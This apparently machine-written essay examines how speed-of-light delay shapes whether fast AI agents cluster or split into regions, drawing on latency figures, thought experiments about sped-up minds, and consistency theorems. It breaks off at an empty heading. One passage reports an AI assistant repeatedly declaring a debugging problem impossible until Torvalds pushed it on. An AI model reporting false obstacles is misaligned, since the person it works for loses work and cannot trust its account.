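# Communication delay and the geography of fast AI agents: clustering, regional separation and oversight

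## Distance, delay and the speed of AI agents

Communication delay between AI agents is the time a message takes to travel from one agent to another. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that works through a task in a loop. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a programming loop in which the agent writes code, runs a tool, checks the result and picks the next step. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay between two places has a minimum that engineering cannot remove. Models keep getting faster, and a faster agent could have done more work during the same delay.

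Suppose two agents are working together to repair a fault in a bank's payment software, one in a data centre in northern Virginia and the other in a data centre near London. The Virginia agent rewrites a file that both agents use and sends the change to London. The message takes about 40 milliseconds to arrive, and the earliest a reply can get back is about 80 milliseconds after the change was sent. Meanwhile, the Virginia agent can wait, or it can keep working on the assumption that the London agent will agree, and undo some work if it doesn't. The bank could move both agents into one building, where a reply takes well under a millisecond, or leave them where they are and let each decide alone about its own half of the software, exchanging results occasionally.

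This choice matters little for two agents, but for millions of them, run by many firms, it would determine whether fast agents gather at a few sites, split into regional groups that act independently, or do both, forming dense clusters that interact little with one another. The people who must monitor, correct or stop the agents would have a different job in each case.

### Latency and bandwidth

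Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and a round trip is the time it takes to send a message and get a reply. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. People use "speed" for both latency and bandwidth, which hides the fact that more bandwidth is much easier to buy than lower latency.

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often part of a word and average about four characters in English. Even a model that writes 17,000 tokens a second produces only about 70 kilobytes of text a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. Latency therefore limits agents that exchange text long before bandwidth does. Bandwidth becomes the limit when they move large files or whole models. A model with 8 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a link of 10 gigabits per second needs about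 13 seconds to carry it, whether to the next street or to Sydney. An operator can shorten those 13 seconds by adding fibre, as the owners of links between data centres do, but more fibre does not reduce the 80 ms latency.

### The physical floor

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. A signal therefore takes half a millisecond to travel 100 km through fibre, or 1 ms for the round trip. In general, the shortest possible round trip through fibre, in milliseconds, is the distance in kilometres divided by 100. The typical times below are round figures for good connections.

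| Separation | Example distance | Floor through fibre | Typical round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 2 m | 0.00002 ms | 0.001 to 0.01 ms |
| Within a building | 300 m | 0.003 ms | 0.01 to 0.5 ms |
| Within a metropolitan area | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 1 to 2 ms |
| Across a continent (New York to Los Angeles) | 4,000 km | 40 ms | 60 to 70 ms |
| Between continents (Virginia to London) | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 75 to 80 ms |
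| Between continents (London to Sydney) | 17,000 km | 170 ms | 250 to 280 ms |

Typical delays are longer than the minimum for several reasons. Cables follow coasts, railways and seabeds, so the path is longer than a straight line. Every router has to read each packet and pass it on. If the outgoing link is busy, the packet queues, and queues grow steeply as a link fills up. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait, measured in the time it takes to send one packet, is the load divided by the spare capacity. That gives a wait of 1 at 50% load, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. If a packet is lost, sending it again adds at least one round trip. Opening a new encrypted connection usually takes two round trips before the first request can leave, so a first answer from across the Atlantic takes about 240 ms.

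These extras make up a much larger share of the delay over short distances. Inside a rack, nearly all of the delay comes from the equipment and almost none from the fibre, which leaves engineers plenty to improve. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the chipmaker Cerebras cut the delay between neighbouring processors from five microseconds (millionths of a second) to two. Engineers can't make a similar cut across the Atlantic, where perfect routing over a perfectly straight fibre would bring the delay from 80 ms down to 59, and a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would still need 39. So as engineering improves, the advantage of being close tends to grow.

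### Relative delay

What 80 ms means to an agent depends on how much it could have done in the meantime. Relative delay puts a round trip in the agent's own steps:

relative delay (tokens) = output speed (tokens per second) × round-trip time (seconds)

According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens per second in Ultrafast, a premium mode that runs on Cerebras hardware and is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. These figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Over an 80 ms transatlantic round trip, the relative delay is then about 4 tokens (a few words) in the standard mode and 60 tokens (a couple of sentences) in Ultrafast. The standard speed is only inferred from two best-case numbers, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured 102 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which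 would make the standard delay about 8 tokens, still only a few words.

Hardware can push the figure much further if the model is small. The startup Taalas makes a chip, the HC1, with a single model built into its circuits, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports 17,000 tokens per second according to the manufacturer and nearly 16,000 in the outlet's own trial of the public demonstration. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, decided against including a video of the demonstration because it would have looked like a screenshot. For the same model, the heise article lists about 230 tokens per second on an Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, and about 1,936 on Cerebras hardware. The relative delay of an Atlantic round trip is therefore about 18 tokens on the H200, 155 on Cerebras and, at the manufacturer's speed,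 1,360 on the HC1. That last figure is about two printed pages by the conversion that Artificial Analysis uses.

Other results fall between these. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's own chip reached 1,459 tokens per second for a single user on GPT-OSS-120B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and about 700 on two larger models. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* cites Cerebras's own figure of more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' independent *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* is Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second.

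The last column of the next table shows how far away a partner can be before a round trip through fibre takes longer than generating one token.

| Model and service or chip | Tokens per second | Origin of the figure | Tokens per 80 ms round trip | Distance worth one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | implied by maker's figures | 4 | 1,850 km |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 102 | independent test | 8 | 980 km |
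| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | maker | 60 | 133 km |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | independent test | 75 | 106 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Jalapeño | 1,459 | maker | 117 | 69 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | maker | over 350 | 23 km |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | maker | 1,360 | 6 km |

A standard GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Paris could consult one in Berlin, roughly 900 km away, in about the time it takes to write a token. An agent on the Taalas chip writes tokens so much faster that it could do this only with an agent in the same town.

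The bottom row needs some discounting because tokens from different models are not equal amounts of thought, and an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 is a weak agent by the standards of late 2026. Taalas also stores its weights at very low precision, mostly three bits each, which reduces quality somewhat. For the strongest models, the better current estimate of relative delay is some tens of tokens per Atlantic round trip. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Harris reports that the Ultrafast mode of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as the standard mode, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a further generation in November 2026.

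The speed gap between small and large models may narrow. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* reports that Taalas's next chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, and that AMD, one of the largest chipmakers, has agreed to buy the company. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern takes a programming task that a Cerebras system finished in 1.5 seconds and guesses that about 10 ms is possible. The guess assumes many separate savings, including terser reasoning, a larger vocabulary so that a program needs only a handful of tokens, hardwired weights and higher clock speeds. Such an agent could write and run a program before a ping (a test message that times a round trip) came back, and could finish eight programs during one exchange across the Atlantic. No one has combined all these savings, and Gwern doubts that anybody would need programs so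 quickly, but hardwired weights arrived within about a year of the 2025 essay. Million-fold speed-ups over human thought are still found only in thought experiments.

### Why output speed overstates an agent's pace

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GLM-5.2* defines output speed as tokens per second after the first piece of the answer has arrived. This leaves out the time before the first piece, which can be nearly the whole wait. In the firm's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had an output speed of 102 tokens per second, but a complete response took 96.5 seconds, and 91.6 of them passed before the first token appeared. A model of this kind reasons at length before it answers. The 80 ms delay across the Atlantic is less than 0.1% of that response time.

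The 2025 essay *Ultra Instinct*, by a roboticist at the company 1X, treats a language model's reaction time as separate from the speed at which it generates text. It puts a modern model's time to first token at about 500 ms and concludes that such a model reacts once or twice a second, more slowly than people do in conversation. The shortest time to first token in the Artificial Analysis comparison is 350 ms, still longer than four network round trips across the Atlantic.

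Whole tasks speed up less than output does. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a collection of tasks from paid knowledge work. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although it writes up to 14 times as fast. If output really was 14 times faster, writing tokens took about 88% of the original run and everything else took a fixed 12%. This fixed time does not shrink, so it fills about two thirds of the shorter run, and even infinitely fast output could not make the whole task more than about 9 times faster. If output was closer to 7 times faster, as the independent measurement of the standard service suggests, the fixed time fills a little over a quarter of the shorter run and the limit is about 20 times.

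Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, makes the same point by dividing an agent's run time into the time to read the prompt, the time to write tokens, and the time spent at every step running a tool, observing what happened and deciding what to do next. Faster chips shorten the writing but don't speed up a test suite or a reboot. Nakamura's example is a graphics driver fault that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, tracked down with AI help. The repair was one line, but reaching it took 24 patches that only added debugging information and 18 restarts of the operating system's core. The AI repeatedly declared the problem impossible to solve, so Torvalds had to keep the search going. Assuming a minute per restart, the restarts alone lasted as long as 13,500 Atlantic round trips. Putting an ocean between the agent and its test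 machine, with one exchange per restart, would have added about a second and a half.

An agent can keep working while it waits for a distant partner to reply, provided that it has something useful to do that does not depend on the reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar feature for tool calls, which lets the model go on reasoning, call other tools or answer independent parts of a request while a tool is still running.

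How much distance matters therefore depends on how many tokens an agent writes between the replies it needs. An agent that needs an answer from another agent across the Atlantic after every 60 tokens waits about 80 ms each time. At 54 tokens per second, it writes for 1.1 seconds between waits, so distance takes about 7% of its time. At 750 tokens per second, it writes for 80 ms, and distance takes half its time. At 17,000, it writes for less than 4 ms and spends 96% of its time waiting. If it needed an answer only every 60,000 tokens, waiting would take about 2% of its time even at 17,000 tokens per second. Fast agents that must consult one another constantly therefore have a strong reason to share a site, but agents that work alone for long stretches or spend their time waiting for slow tools or people have little reason to.

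### Concentration, authority and ownership

Agents can be centralized in three ways, which can occur separately. If agents do gather, they are physically concentrated, meaning that many run in few places, whoever owns or directs them. Central authority means one point makes decisions for many agents, wherever they run. Common ownership means one party owns the agents, or the model or machines behind them.

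Physical concentration and central authority can easily occur separately. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through its own interface and through the cloud services Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock. Suppose that two rival banks rent the model through Bedrock and that Amazon runs both banks' agents in one building in Virginia. OpenAI owns the model and Amazon owns the machines. The agents are physically concentrated, but no central authority directs both groups, because each bank gives its own agents their orders and tells the other bank nothing. If one bank then spreads its agents over Virginia, Dublin and Singapore and has a single scheduling program in Virginia assign every task, its agents are dispersed but fully under central authority, although orders to Singapore now take longer to arrive because they must cross an ocean.

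A cluster of agents doesn't prove that delay caused it, because power, land, chip supply and law also affect where agents run. Under OpenAI's terms, Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra is available with a guarantee that data stays in the United States or with no regional guarantee, but not with a guarantee that data stays in the European Union. A European firm that must keep its data in the EU therefore cannot use the model at that speed, regardless of its distance from the servers.

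Fragmentation is the division of a population into groups that act on different information or decide without one another. The rival banks' agents in Virginia are in the same building, where a message could cross in microseconds, but they are fragmented because their owners want them to be. Distance can also fragment agents whose owner wants them to work together. If the two agents repairing the payment software both ran at 17,000 tokens per second, each could write a full page before the other's first line arrived, and a second page before it received any objection to its own first line.

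## Thought experiments about very fast minds

Years before language models could work as agents, several writers asked how communication delay would affect very fast minds. Most were thinking of uploads, also called brain emulations or "ems", which are human brains scanned in detail and run as software. An upload on a faster computer would experience more time in each second. Sped up a million times, it would live through a year of this subjective time in about 30 seconds. The writers' arguments only partly apply to AI agents. The speed of light limits how quickly any software can communicate over a distance, but a language model need not share a human's boredom, customs or wish to impress others.

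### Delay compared with the speed of thought

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, divides the time a message takes by the duration of the brain's fastest basic event, the firing of a nerve cell, which takes about a millisecond. The result is a form of relative delay, measured in nerve impulses instead of tokens.

| Situation | Delay of a long-distance message | Delay divided by the mind's basic step |
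|---|---|---|
| Humans with messengers | months | 10⁹ |
| Humans with today's networks | 200 to 300 ms | 10² |
| Minds sped up a million times, same networks | 2 to 3.5 subjective days | 10⁸ |
| Minds sped up a billion times, same networks | 6 to 10 subjective years | 10¹¹ |

When the ratio was near 10⁹, new ideas arose in each place faster than they could travel, so languages split into dialects and dialects became new languages. Modern networks lowered the ratio to a few hundred, and according to the post, cultures have begun to converge, although the author admits that this is hard to measure. Faster minds would raise the ratio again even if networks got no slower, and the author infers that cultures would then diverge again.

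At a speed-up of a million, light covers 300 metres per subjective second, about the pace of a jetliner. Real-time conversation would be possible only within a building, and a distant website would take a subjective day or two to answer, so it would make sense to keep a local copy of most of the internet. For the last row of the table, where years pass between question and answer, the post rates a global government, or even a modern market, as unlikely or impossible. It says the same of a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

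The historical comparison is weaker than the table suggests. The post compares the figure of 10⁸ for minds sped up a million times to the Roman Empire and to the United States before the Civil War. The Pony Express took about ten days, or nearly 10⁹ milliseconds, to carry a letter from Missouri to California, and a letter from Rome to a distant province could take weeks. Million-fold minds would therefore be in closer touch across the whole Earth than Romans were across their empire, which lasted for centuries.

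Fast minds would, however, have far more time to drift apart. By the post's estimate, one ancestral language took five to six thousand years to split into the Indo-European languages, which include English, Russian and Hindi. A society running a million times faster than ours would experience that much time in about two days.

### How many minds can hold a conversation

The engineer Keith Henson raises the same worry in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* and estimates how much faster than brains uploads could run. Henson expects uploads to run as fast as they can, because people find intelligence attractive and quick thinking is part of it, so they would keep speeding up to outdo each other. Henson compares a brain's equivalent clock rate of about 200 cycles per second with 200 million for modest hardware, which gives a millionfold speedup.

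Henson then assumes that people can put up with a round trip of at most two subjective seconds in something like a telephone call. The greatest distance between two speakers follows:

greatest distance = speed of light × tolerated round trip ÷ (2 × speed-up)

The formula divides by 2 because the signal must go and come back. With light travelling at 300,000 km per second, if a mind sped up a million times experiences the round trip as two seconds, the distance is 300 metres.

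A community in which everyone can talk to everyone therefore has to fit inside a sphere 300 metres across. Henson spreads the minds over its surface in a single layer and puts it deep in the ocean for cooling. The surface area is π × 300², or about 283,000 square metres. Each mind occupies a cube 10 cm on a side, about the size of a coffee cup, a volume Henson takes from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. At 100 minds per square metre, the sphere holds about 28 million.

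The economist Robin Hanson's response, *Henson On Ems*, summarizes this as a sphere with a 300-metre radius, which must be a slip. A sphere that size has four times the area of the original and would hold about 113 million minds. A mind on one side would wait four subjective seconds for a reply from the opposite side.

A tenfold speed-up divides the permitted distance by ten. Area goes with the square of distance, so the population falls a hundredfold.

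| Speed-up | Width of the community | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 km | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 300 m | 28 million |
| 10,000,000 | 30 m | 280,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 3 m | 2,800 |

Henson calls the result "a physics-enforced oligarchy" because the fastest communities have room for very few minds. Each tenfold speed-up cuts the population a hundredfold because the minds form a single layer on the sphere's surface. If they could fill the whole sphere, the million-fold community would hold about 14 billion, and each tenfold speed-up would cut the number a thousandfold. But minds packed solid would leave no room for the water needed to cool them. Henson gives each mind 20 kilowatts, which a litre of water per second can carry away while warming by about 5°C. Signals travel more slowly in glass fibre, which would shrink the million-fold sphere to 200 metres across and its population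 to about 12.6 million.

Some of Henson's longer delays don't follow from these premises. For a mind sped up a million times, the article gives a round trip of three subjective days to the far side of the Earth, two months to the Moon and 2,169 years to the far side of the Earth's orbit. At the speed of light, the figures are about a day and a half, one month and 63 years. Henson uses the 2,169 years to argue that no single political body could wait so long for an answer, but 63 years, though still very slow, is within one human lifetime.

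### Where fast minds would gather

Bostrom reached a milder conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). Light is roughly a million times as fast as a jet plane, so a mind sped up a million times would need about as much subjective time to cross the globe as a traveller needs today. A long-distance call would take as long as going there in person, though it would use less bandwidth. Bostrom suggests that fast minds with a lot to say to each other might move closer together, and that very fast minds which must interact constantly, such as a work team, may move into computers in the same building to avoid the opportunity cost of waiting, meaning the value of what they could have done instead. In this passage, Bostrom limits the prediction to minds that need one another often and does not predict that cultures would break apart.

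The most detailed forecast is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies standard economics and physics to a world where ems (emulated human brains) do most of the work. It places most ems in a few dense cities because ems, like people, gain from being close together. They can meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, which removes much of the traffic congestion that limits human cities. The chapter *Infrastructure* describes these cities as concentrations of computing and communication hardware, where high prices near the centre lead builders to build higher, dig deeper and use denser computers. Most of such a city might be too hot or toxic for ordinary humans to enter.

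The typical em in this forecast runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human, and two ems must be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably. Light travels the 30 km there and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which is a tenth of a subjective second. Robin Hanson wants the delay to be shorter than a person's reaction time, and this tenth of a second is 20 times as strict as Keith Henson's two seconds. Under the stricter standard, the million-fold sphere would be 15 metres across and hold about 70,000 minds instead of 28 million.

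Delay plays a fairly small part in Hanson's forecast. Dense cities form because workers benefit from being near each other, as they do now, and because ems no longer have to commute. Delay mainly limits how far apart ems can be and still meet. A reader who doubted that delay is a problem for fast minds could therefore still accept the forecast of dense cities.

Hanson also expects ems' speeds to cluster at levels about a factor of eight apart, and thinks cities might divide into districts by speed. Faster ems and those with closely connected tasks would tend to be in the centre, although the very fastest would often be at the edge. Bostrom similarly expects a fast mind to deal mainly with other fast minds, because humans would seem extremely slow to it. Two minds in neighbouring buildings could therefore have little contact if one thinks a thousand times faster than the other.

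Robin Hanson and the LessWrong post seem to contradict each other on central authority, but the difference is mostly in the speeds they consider. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among people, partly because a leader can run faster than everybody else. At 1,000 times human speed, a message that takes 200 to 300 ms arrives after three to five subjective minutes, which is no great obstacle to a world government. The post's doubts concern minds a million times faster than that. Running the leader faster would speed up decisions but not the delivery of orders to another continent.

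### From clusters to separation

If long waits are a burden to fast minds, they have a reason to gather, and groups too far apart for conversation will learn little of one another's latest work. But separation isn't inevitable, because the minds that need one another would form a single cluster if they could all fit in one place and were free to go there.

Predicting separate clusters requires a further assumption, such as Henson's population limit. Under that limit, eight billion minds sped up a million times would need about 280 communities of 28 million each. They would need about 28,000 communities at ten million times and only three at 100,000 times. The number of communities grows with the square of the speed-up, so on these assumptions clusters become denser and more numerous as minds get faster.

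A site can also run short of power or cooling long before its agents are too far apart to talk, and owners or laws can restrict agents to particular countries. The agents that cannot join the main cluster then form another, and delay keeps the two apart.

Small communities could still add up to a large population. Tim Freeman, a reader who commented on Henson's article, agreed that organized communities of fast minds might be small, but pointed out that each could found others like itself, so the universe would still fill up with computers, controlled by "squabbling fiefdoms".

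### How much delay a society can tolerate

Henson's calculation depends entirely on the two-second figure. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson argues that the distance over which people can talk without delay has never been very important for the size of cities or cultures. Integrated cultures existed when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures exist today although almost anyone can phone anyone. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. Hanson thinks ems might well have some unit of organization the size of the area within which they can talk easily, but that important dealings would also take place at larger scales.

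The same formula works with other tolerances. If the right comparison is a commute of an hour each way, the tolerated round trip is two hours. Two weeks would be a conservative figure if the comparison is instead with the post of earlier centuries.

| Tolerated round trip, subjective | Human equivalent | Greatest distance at 1,000× | Greatest distance at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | sharing a virtual room | 15 km | 15 m |
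| 2 seconds | a telephone call | 300 km | 300 m |
| 2 hours | commuting to a meeting and back | anywhere on Earth | 1,080 km |
| 2 weeks | letters by courier | anywhere on Earth | anywhere on Earth |

A "city" of minds running a million times as fast as people could stretch from Paris to Rome if its members accepted communication delays that felt as long as a commute. If they accepted delays that felt as long as waiting for a letter, the whole planet could remain one society until minds ran about nine million times as fast as people do. The
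 assumed tolerance for delay affects the answer far more than any uncertainty about cables, and none of these authors has evidence about which tolerance would apply to software.

The point about commuting can be answered. People travel to work because they need to be in the same room, and uploads can send messages instead. If travel time has limited human cities, message time might limit upload cities, which is close to Henson's claim. The historical objection is harder to answer. Henson notes that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, but says it isn't clear how such examples would apply to uploads. Rome's messages had already been slow for centuries by then. Large empires stayed united by giving distant governors wide powers, though this meant the capital gave up control of daily affairs. An owner of fast agents at several sites could do the same.

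The best counterargument is that how much delay minds can tolerate depends on their work. People editing a shared document line by line benefit from two-second replies, while two laboratories on separate projects can manage with weekly letters. A population of fast minds would do both kinds of work, so one would expect tight groups inside looser ones, as Hanson does, and no single community size.

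### Waiting, longer messages and moving

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that an electronic mind needn't always run at full speed. One travelling to another star could slow itself down until the trip seemed short. A reader of Henson's article pointed out that the backers of Magellan's three-year voyage did not sit idle until the ships came back. Similarly, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster could run a thousand times as many projects and attend to each when its answer arrived. It could also put more into each message, as letter writers did when the post was slow.

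These replies address impatience, but an AI agent may not feel any, so arguments from frustration or boredom matter little for it. The replies work less well against the problem of information going out of date. Suppose two agents manage the same bank account from different continents. If one of them slows down while it waits, the wait seems shorter, but the balance can still change before the message arrives, and a faster competitor will have used the time. Longer messages reduce the number of round trips, but the sender has to guess what the other agent would have asked. Trading firms, Henson's only present-day example, already pay to put their computers close to an exchange for similar reasons.

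Some problems that look like delay are shortages of bandwidth, which an operator can fix by paying for more connections. In the LessWrong post, each connection's subjective bandwidth shrinks along with the subjective speed of light, so a gigabyte per second feels like an old modem to a mind sped up a million times. The post's main example is sending a whole mind of 10¹⁴ bytes over all the transatlantic fibre of 2011, with a total capacity it puts at 8 terabits per second. At that rate the transfer takes about 100 seconds (the post gives ten), or about 3,000 subjective years for a mind sped up a billion times. With a thousand times as much fibre, it would take a tenth of a second.

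Minds can also move closer together instead of holding a long conversation at a distance. Henson suggests that a community keep about a tenth of its brains empty, so that two minds who want to talk without delay can do a "core swap" and become neighbours. Moving would be much easier for an AI agent than for an upload if the same model already runs at both sites, because only the agent's working notes have to be sent. A history of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of text, which a 10-gigabit link can send in a third of a millisecond. An agent could therefore be in London about 40 ms after leaving Virginia, plus the time the new machine needs to read the notes. It could then exchange any number of messages with its London partner at local speed. Such agents might cluster for a task and then disperse, a possibility that comparisons with human cities and empires tend to obscure.

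### The price of speed

Henson's uploads run as fast as hardware allows because speed is attractive. Hanson replies that ems (uploaded minds) don't reproduce through sex, and that competition would weed out those who spent heavily on it. He adds that few people live like billionaires, even though it would impress others, because they can't afford to. Running an em a million times faster should cost about a million times more.

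*The Age of Em* makes this a general rule, with an em's running cost roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. The same budget could pay for one mind at a million times human speed, a thousand minds at a thousand times, or a million minds at human speed. If a job divides easily, the slower minds get just as much done, and distance hampers them far less. Speed is worth paying for when each step depends on the one before, or when somebody has to keep up with many others, so Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast.

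Hanson's derivation of the 1,000 figure came up in an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. He estimates that an em economy would double about once a month. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 83 years in that month and then have to retire. A slower em's job would change before its career ended. If the economy grew more slowly, the same reasoning would give a lower typical speed and let workers be farther apart.

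Henson's population figures also depend on how much hardware a faster mind needs. The article gives each mind the same 10 cm cube at every speed. It assumes that the hardware is a thousand times as efficient as brain tissue, so a mind running a million times as fast as a brain uses only a thousand times the power. If a tenfold speed-up required ten times as much hardware of the same density, each mind would take up ten times the space. The population would then fall a thousandfold for each tenfold speed-up, and the fastest communities would be tiny, though fewer minds would want to pay for membership.

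### Clock rates and the speed of thought

Both Henson and the LessWrong post get a million-fold speedup by comparing clock rates. The post assumes that a brain takes about 1,000 basic steps for one second of thought, so a chip of similar design running at a billion cycles per second would complete the same steps in a millionth of a second. The billion-fold case also assumes a hundred times the clock rate and a design ten times as efficient.

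*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from about 2024, explains why clock speed is a misleading guide to how fast language models think. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, but fetching a number from its nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) takes about 30 cycles. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model performs at least 200 of these in sequence for each token, because each layer needs the output of the one before. That makes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles, per token, which is a rate of 50 tokens per second.

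The essay treated 50 tokens per second as close to the practical limit for large models at the time. Chips have since passed that speed, and the Taalas HC1 generates tokens 340 times as fast, though with a much smaller model. The essay's reasoning still holds because the gain came from wiring the model into the chip and owed little to faster clocks.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied in the comments that a model with dedicated circuits for every connection could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. For a model of 175 billion weights, that would take about 310,000 times as many arithmetic units as an Nvidia H100 contains. The essay's author answered that a single chip with that many units would be so large that the time light takes to cross it would slow its clock. The engineer would use thousands of small chips, each with its own clock, but signals would still need time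 to pass between them. A very fast mind would therefore face communication delays within its own hardware, even if it never communicated with another mind. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because slower machines that share their circuits among many users earn more from the same silicon.

Clock rates aside, AI models do have some speed advantage over humans. Another comment puts 50 tokens per second at perhaps 20 words per second, compared with about one for a quick typist. On that scale, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes about 300 times as fast as a person, and the HC1 about 6,800 times. At those speeds, Henson's formula allows partners to be about 670 km and 30 km apart, respectively, if signals travel through fibre. Typing speed overstates the machines' advantage because it ignores the quality of the output, which the same essay argues has to count too.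 GPT-4 took longer over each token than GPT-3.5, but it was arguably the faster thinker on any task that GPT-3.5 could not do.

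## What theory says about agreement over distance

The delay a population of software agents could tolerate depends partly on what the agents have to agree about. Computer scientists have proved how long machines that share data must wait for one another, and which tasks they can finish without waiting. These theorems apply to any machines that exchange messages, so they don't depend on guesses about how patient the agents would be.

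### Two copies of the same data

The two agents repairing a bank's payment software are in Virginia and London, 40 ms apart. Each site keeps its own copy of the shared data so that its agent can read it quickly. The data include two flags, "Virginia is editing" and "London is editing", which are meant to stop both agents from editing the payment file at the same time. Both flags start at "no". Before editing the file, an agent sets its own flag to "yes" and then reads the other agent's flag. It edits the file only if the other flag is still "no".

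Whether the agents succeed depends on the consistency of the data, meaning how closely the copies agree when agents read them. Suppose the Virginia agent sets its flag and receives confirmation, and the London agent reads that flag 10 ms later.

Under linearizability, every operation appears to take effect on a single copy of the data at one instant between its start and its finish. The London agent must read "yes" because the change in Virginia finished before the read began.

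Under sequential consistency, all operations must fit into one order that keeps each site's own operations in sequence, but this order need not match real time. The London agent may therefore read "no" even after Virginia has made the change. The flags still ensure that at least one agent holds back. Each agent sets a flag before it reads one, so the last of the four operations must be a read, which comes after both changes and returns "yes".

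Eventual consistency requires only that the copies agree at some point after the changes stop and the messages get through. Until then, both agents may read "no" and edit the file. *Safety and Liveness* (2012) explains that eventual consistency guarantees that something good will happen in the end, but doesn't by itself rule out anything bad happening first.

### The minimum wait

The Lipton-Sandberg bound gives the least time that the flags need in order to work:

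worst-case write time + worst-case read time ≥ one-way delay

To see why, suppose that setting one flag and reading the other took 30 ms in total, and that both agents started at noon. Both would finish before any message had crossed the Atlantic. The Virginia agent would see exactly what it would see if the London agent were idle, so it would read "no". The London agent would read "no" for the same reason, and both would edit the file. The two steps must therefore take at least 40 ms together.

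Because the bound applies to the sum of read and write times, a designer can choose which operation is slow. Suppose the agents read the shared data 99 times for every change. The average wait per operation is 0.4 ms if reads are instant and writes take 40 ms, but 39.6 ms if writes are instant and reads take 40 ms. *PRAM* (Sandberg and Lipton, 1988) instead proposes a shared memory that is faster because its copies can disagree.

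Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, made the bound's timing assumptions precise. They proved that the bound holds even if all clocks agree perfectly and every message takes the same known time, so better clocks can't remove the wait. They also found methods that match the bound. In one of them, a site that changes a flag sends the change to the other sites, waits 40 ms and then changes its own copy, so that every copy changes at the same moment. Linearizability requires no more waiting than sequential consistency under these ideal conditions.

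In practice, clocks disagree and message delays vary. Attiya and Welch proved that if delays can vary by u and at least three machines use the data, a linearizable read can take at least u/4 and a linearizable write at least u/2. If messages take between 40 and 60 ms, u is 20 ms, so some reads take at least 5 ms and some writes at least 10 ms. Sequential consistency still allows either reads or writes to be instant; with their method, the other operation takes up to twice the longest one-way delay.

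Attiya and Welch's result on queues applies most directly to agents that share a to-do list. Adding a job to the list can be instant, but removing one must take at least the one-way delay in the worst case, even if the agents have perfect clocks and the list guarantees only sequential consistency. If it took less, agents in Virginia and London could both take the same job before either heard from the other.

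*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) collects such results to show which operations must wait for the network. The strongest guarantee that needs no waiting is causal consistency, under which an agent that sees a change also sees the changes that led to it. If the London agent comments on a new version of the file, anyone who can see the comment can also see that version.

| Guarantee | Can London read "no" after Virginia's change? | Can both agents read "no"? | Operations that wait for the network |
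|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | no | no | reads and writes |
| Sequential consistency | yes | no | reads or writes |
| Causal consistency | yes | yes | none |
| Eventual consistency | yes | yes | none |

These bounds assume that every message arrives, that computing takes no time and that each process runs only one operation at a time. They limit how soon an agent can act on shared data, but not what other work it does in the meantime. They also don't determine where the agents are located. Owners can shorten the wait by moving agents closer together, avoid it by accepting that copies of the data will sometimes disagree, or accept it only for the few operations that need it.

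### Broken links and normal running

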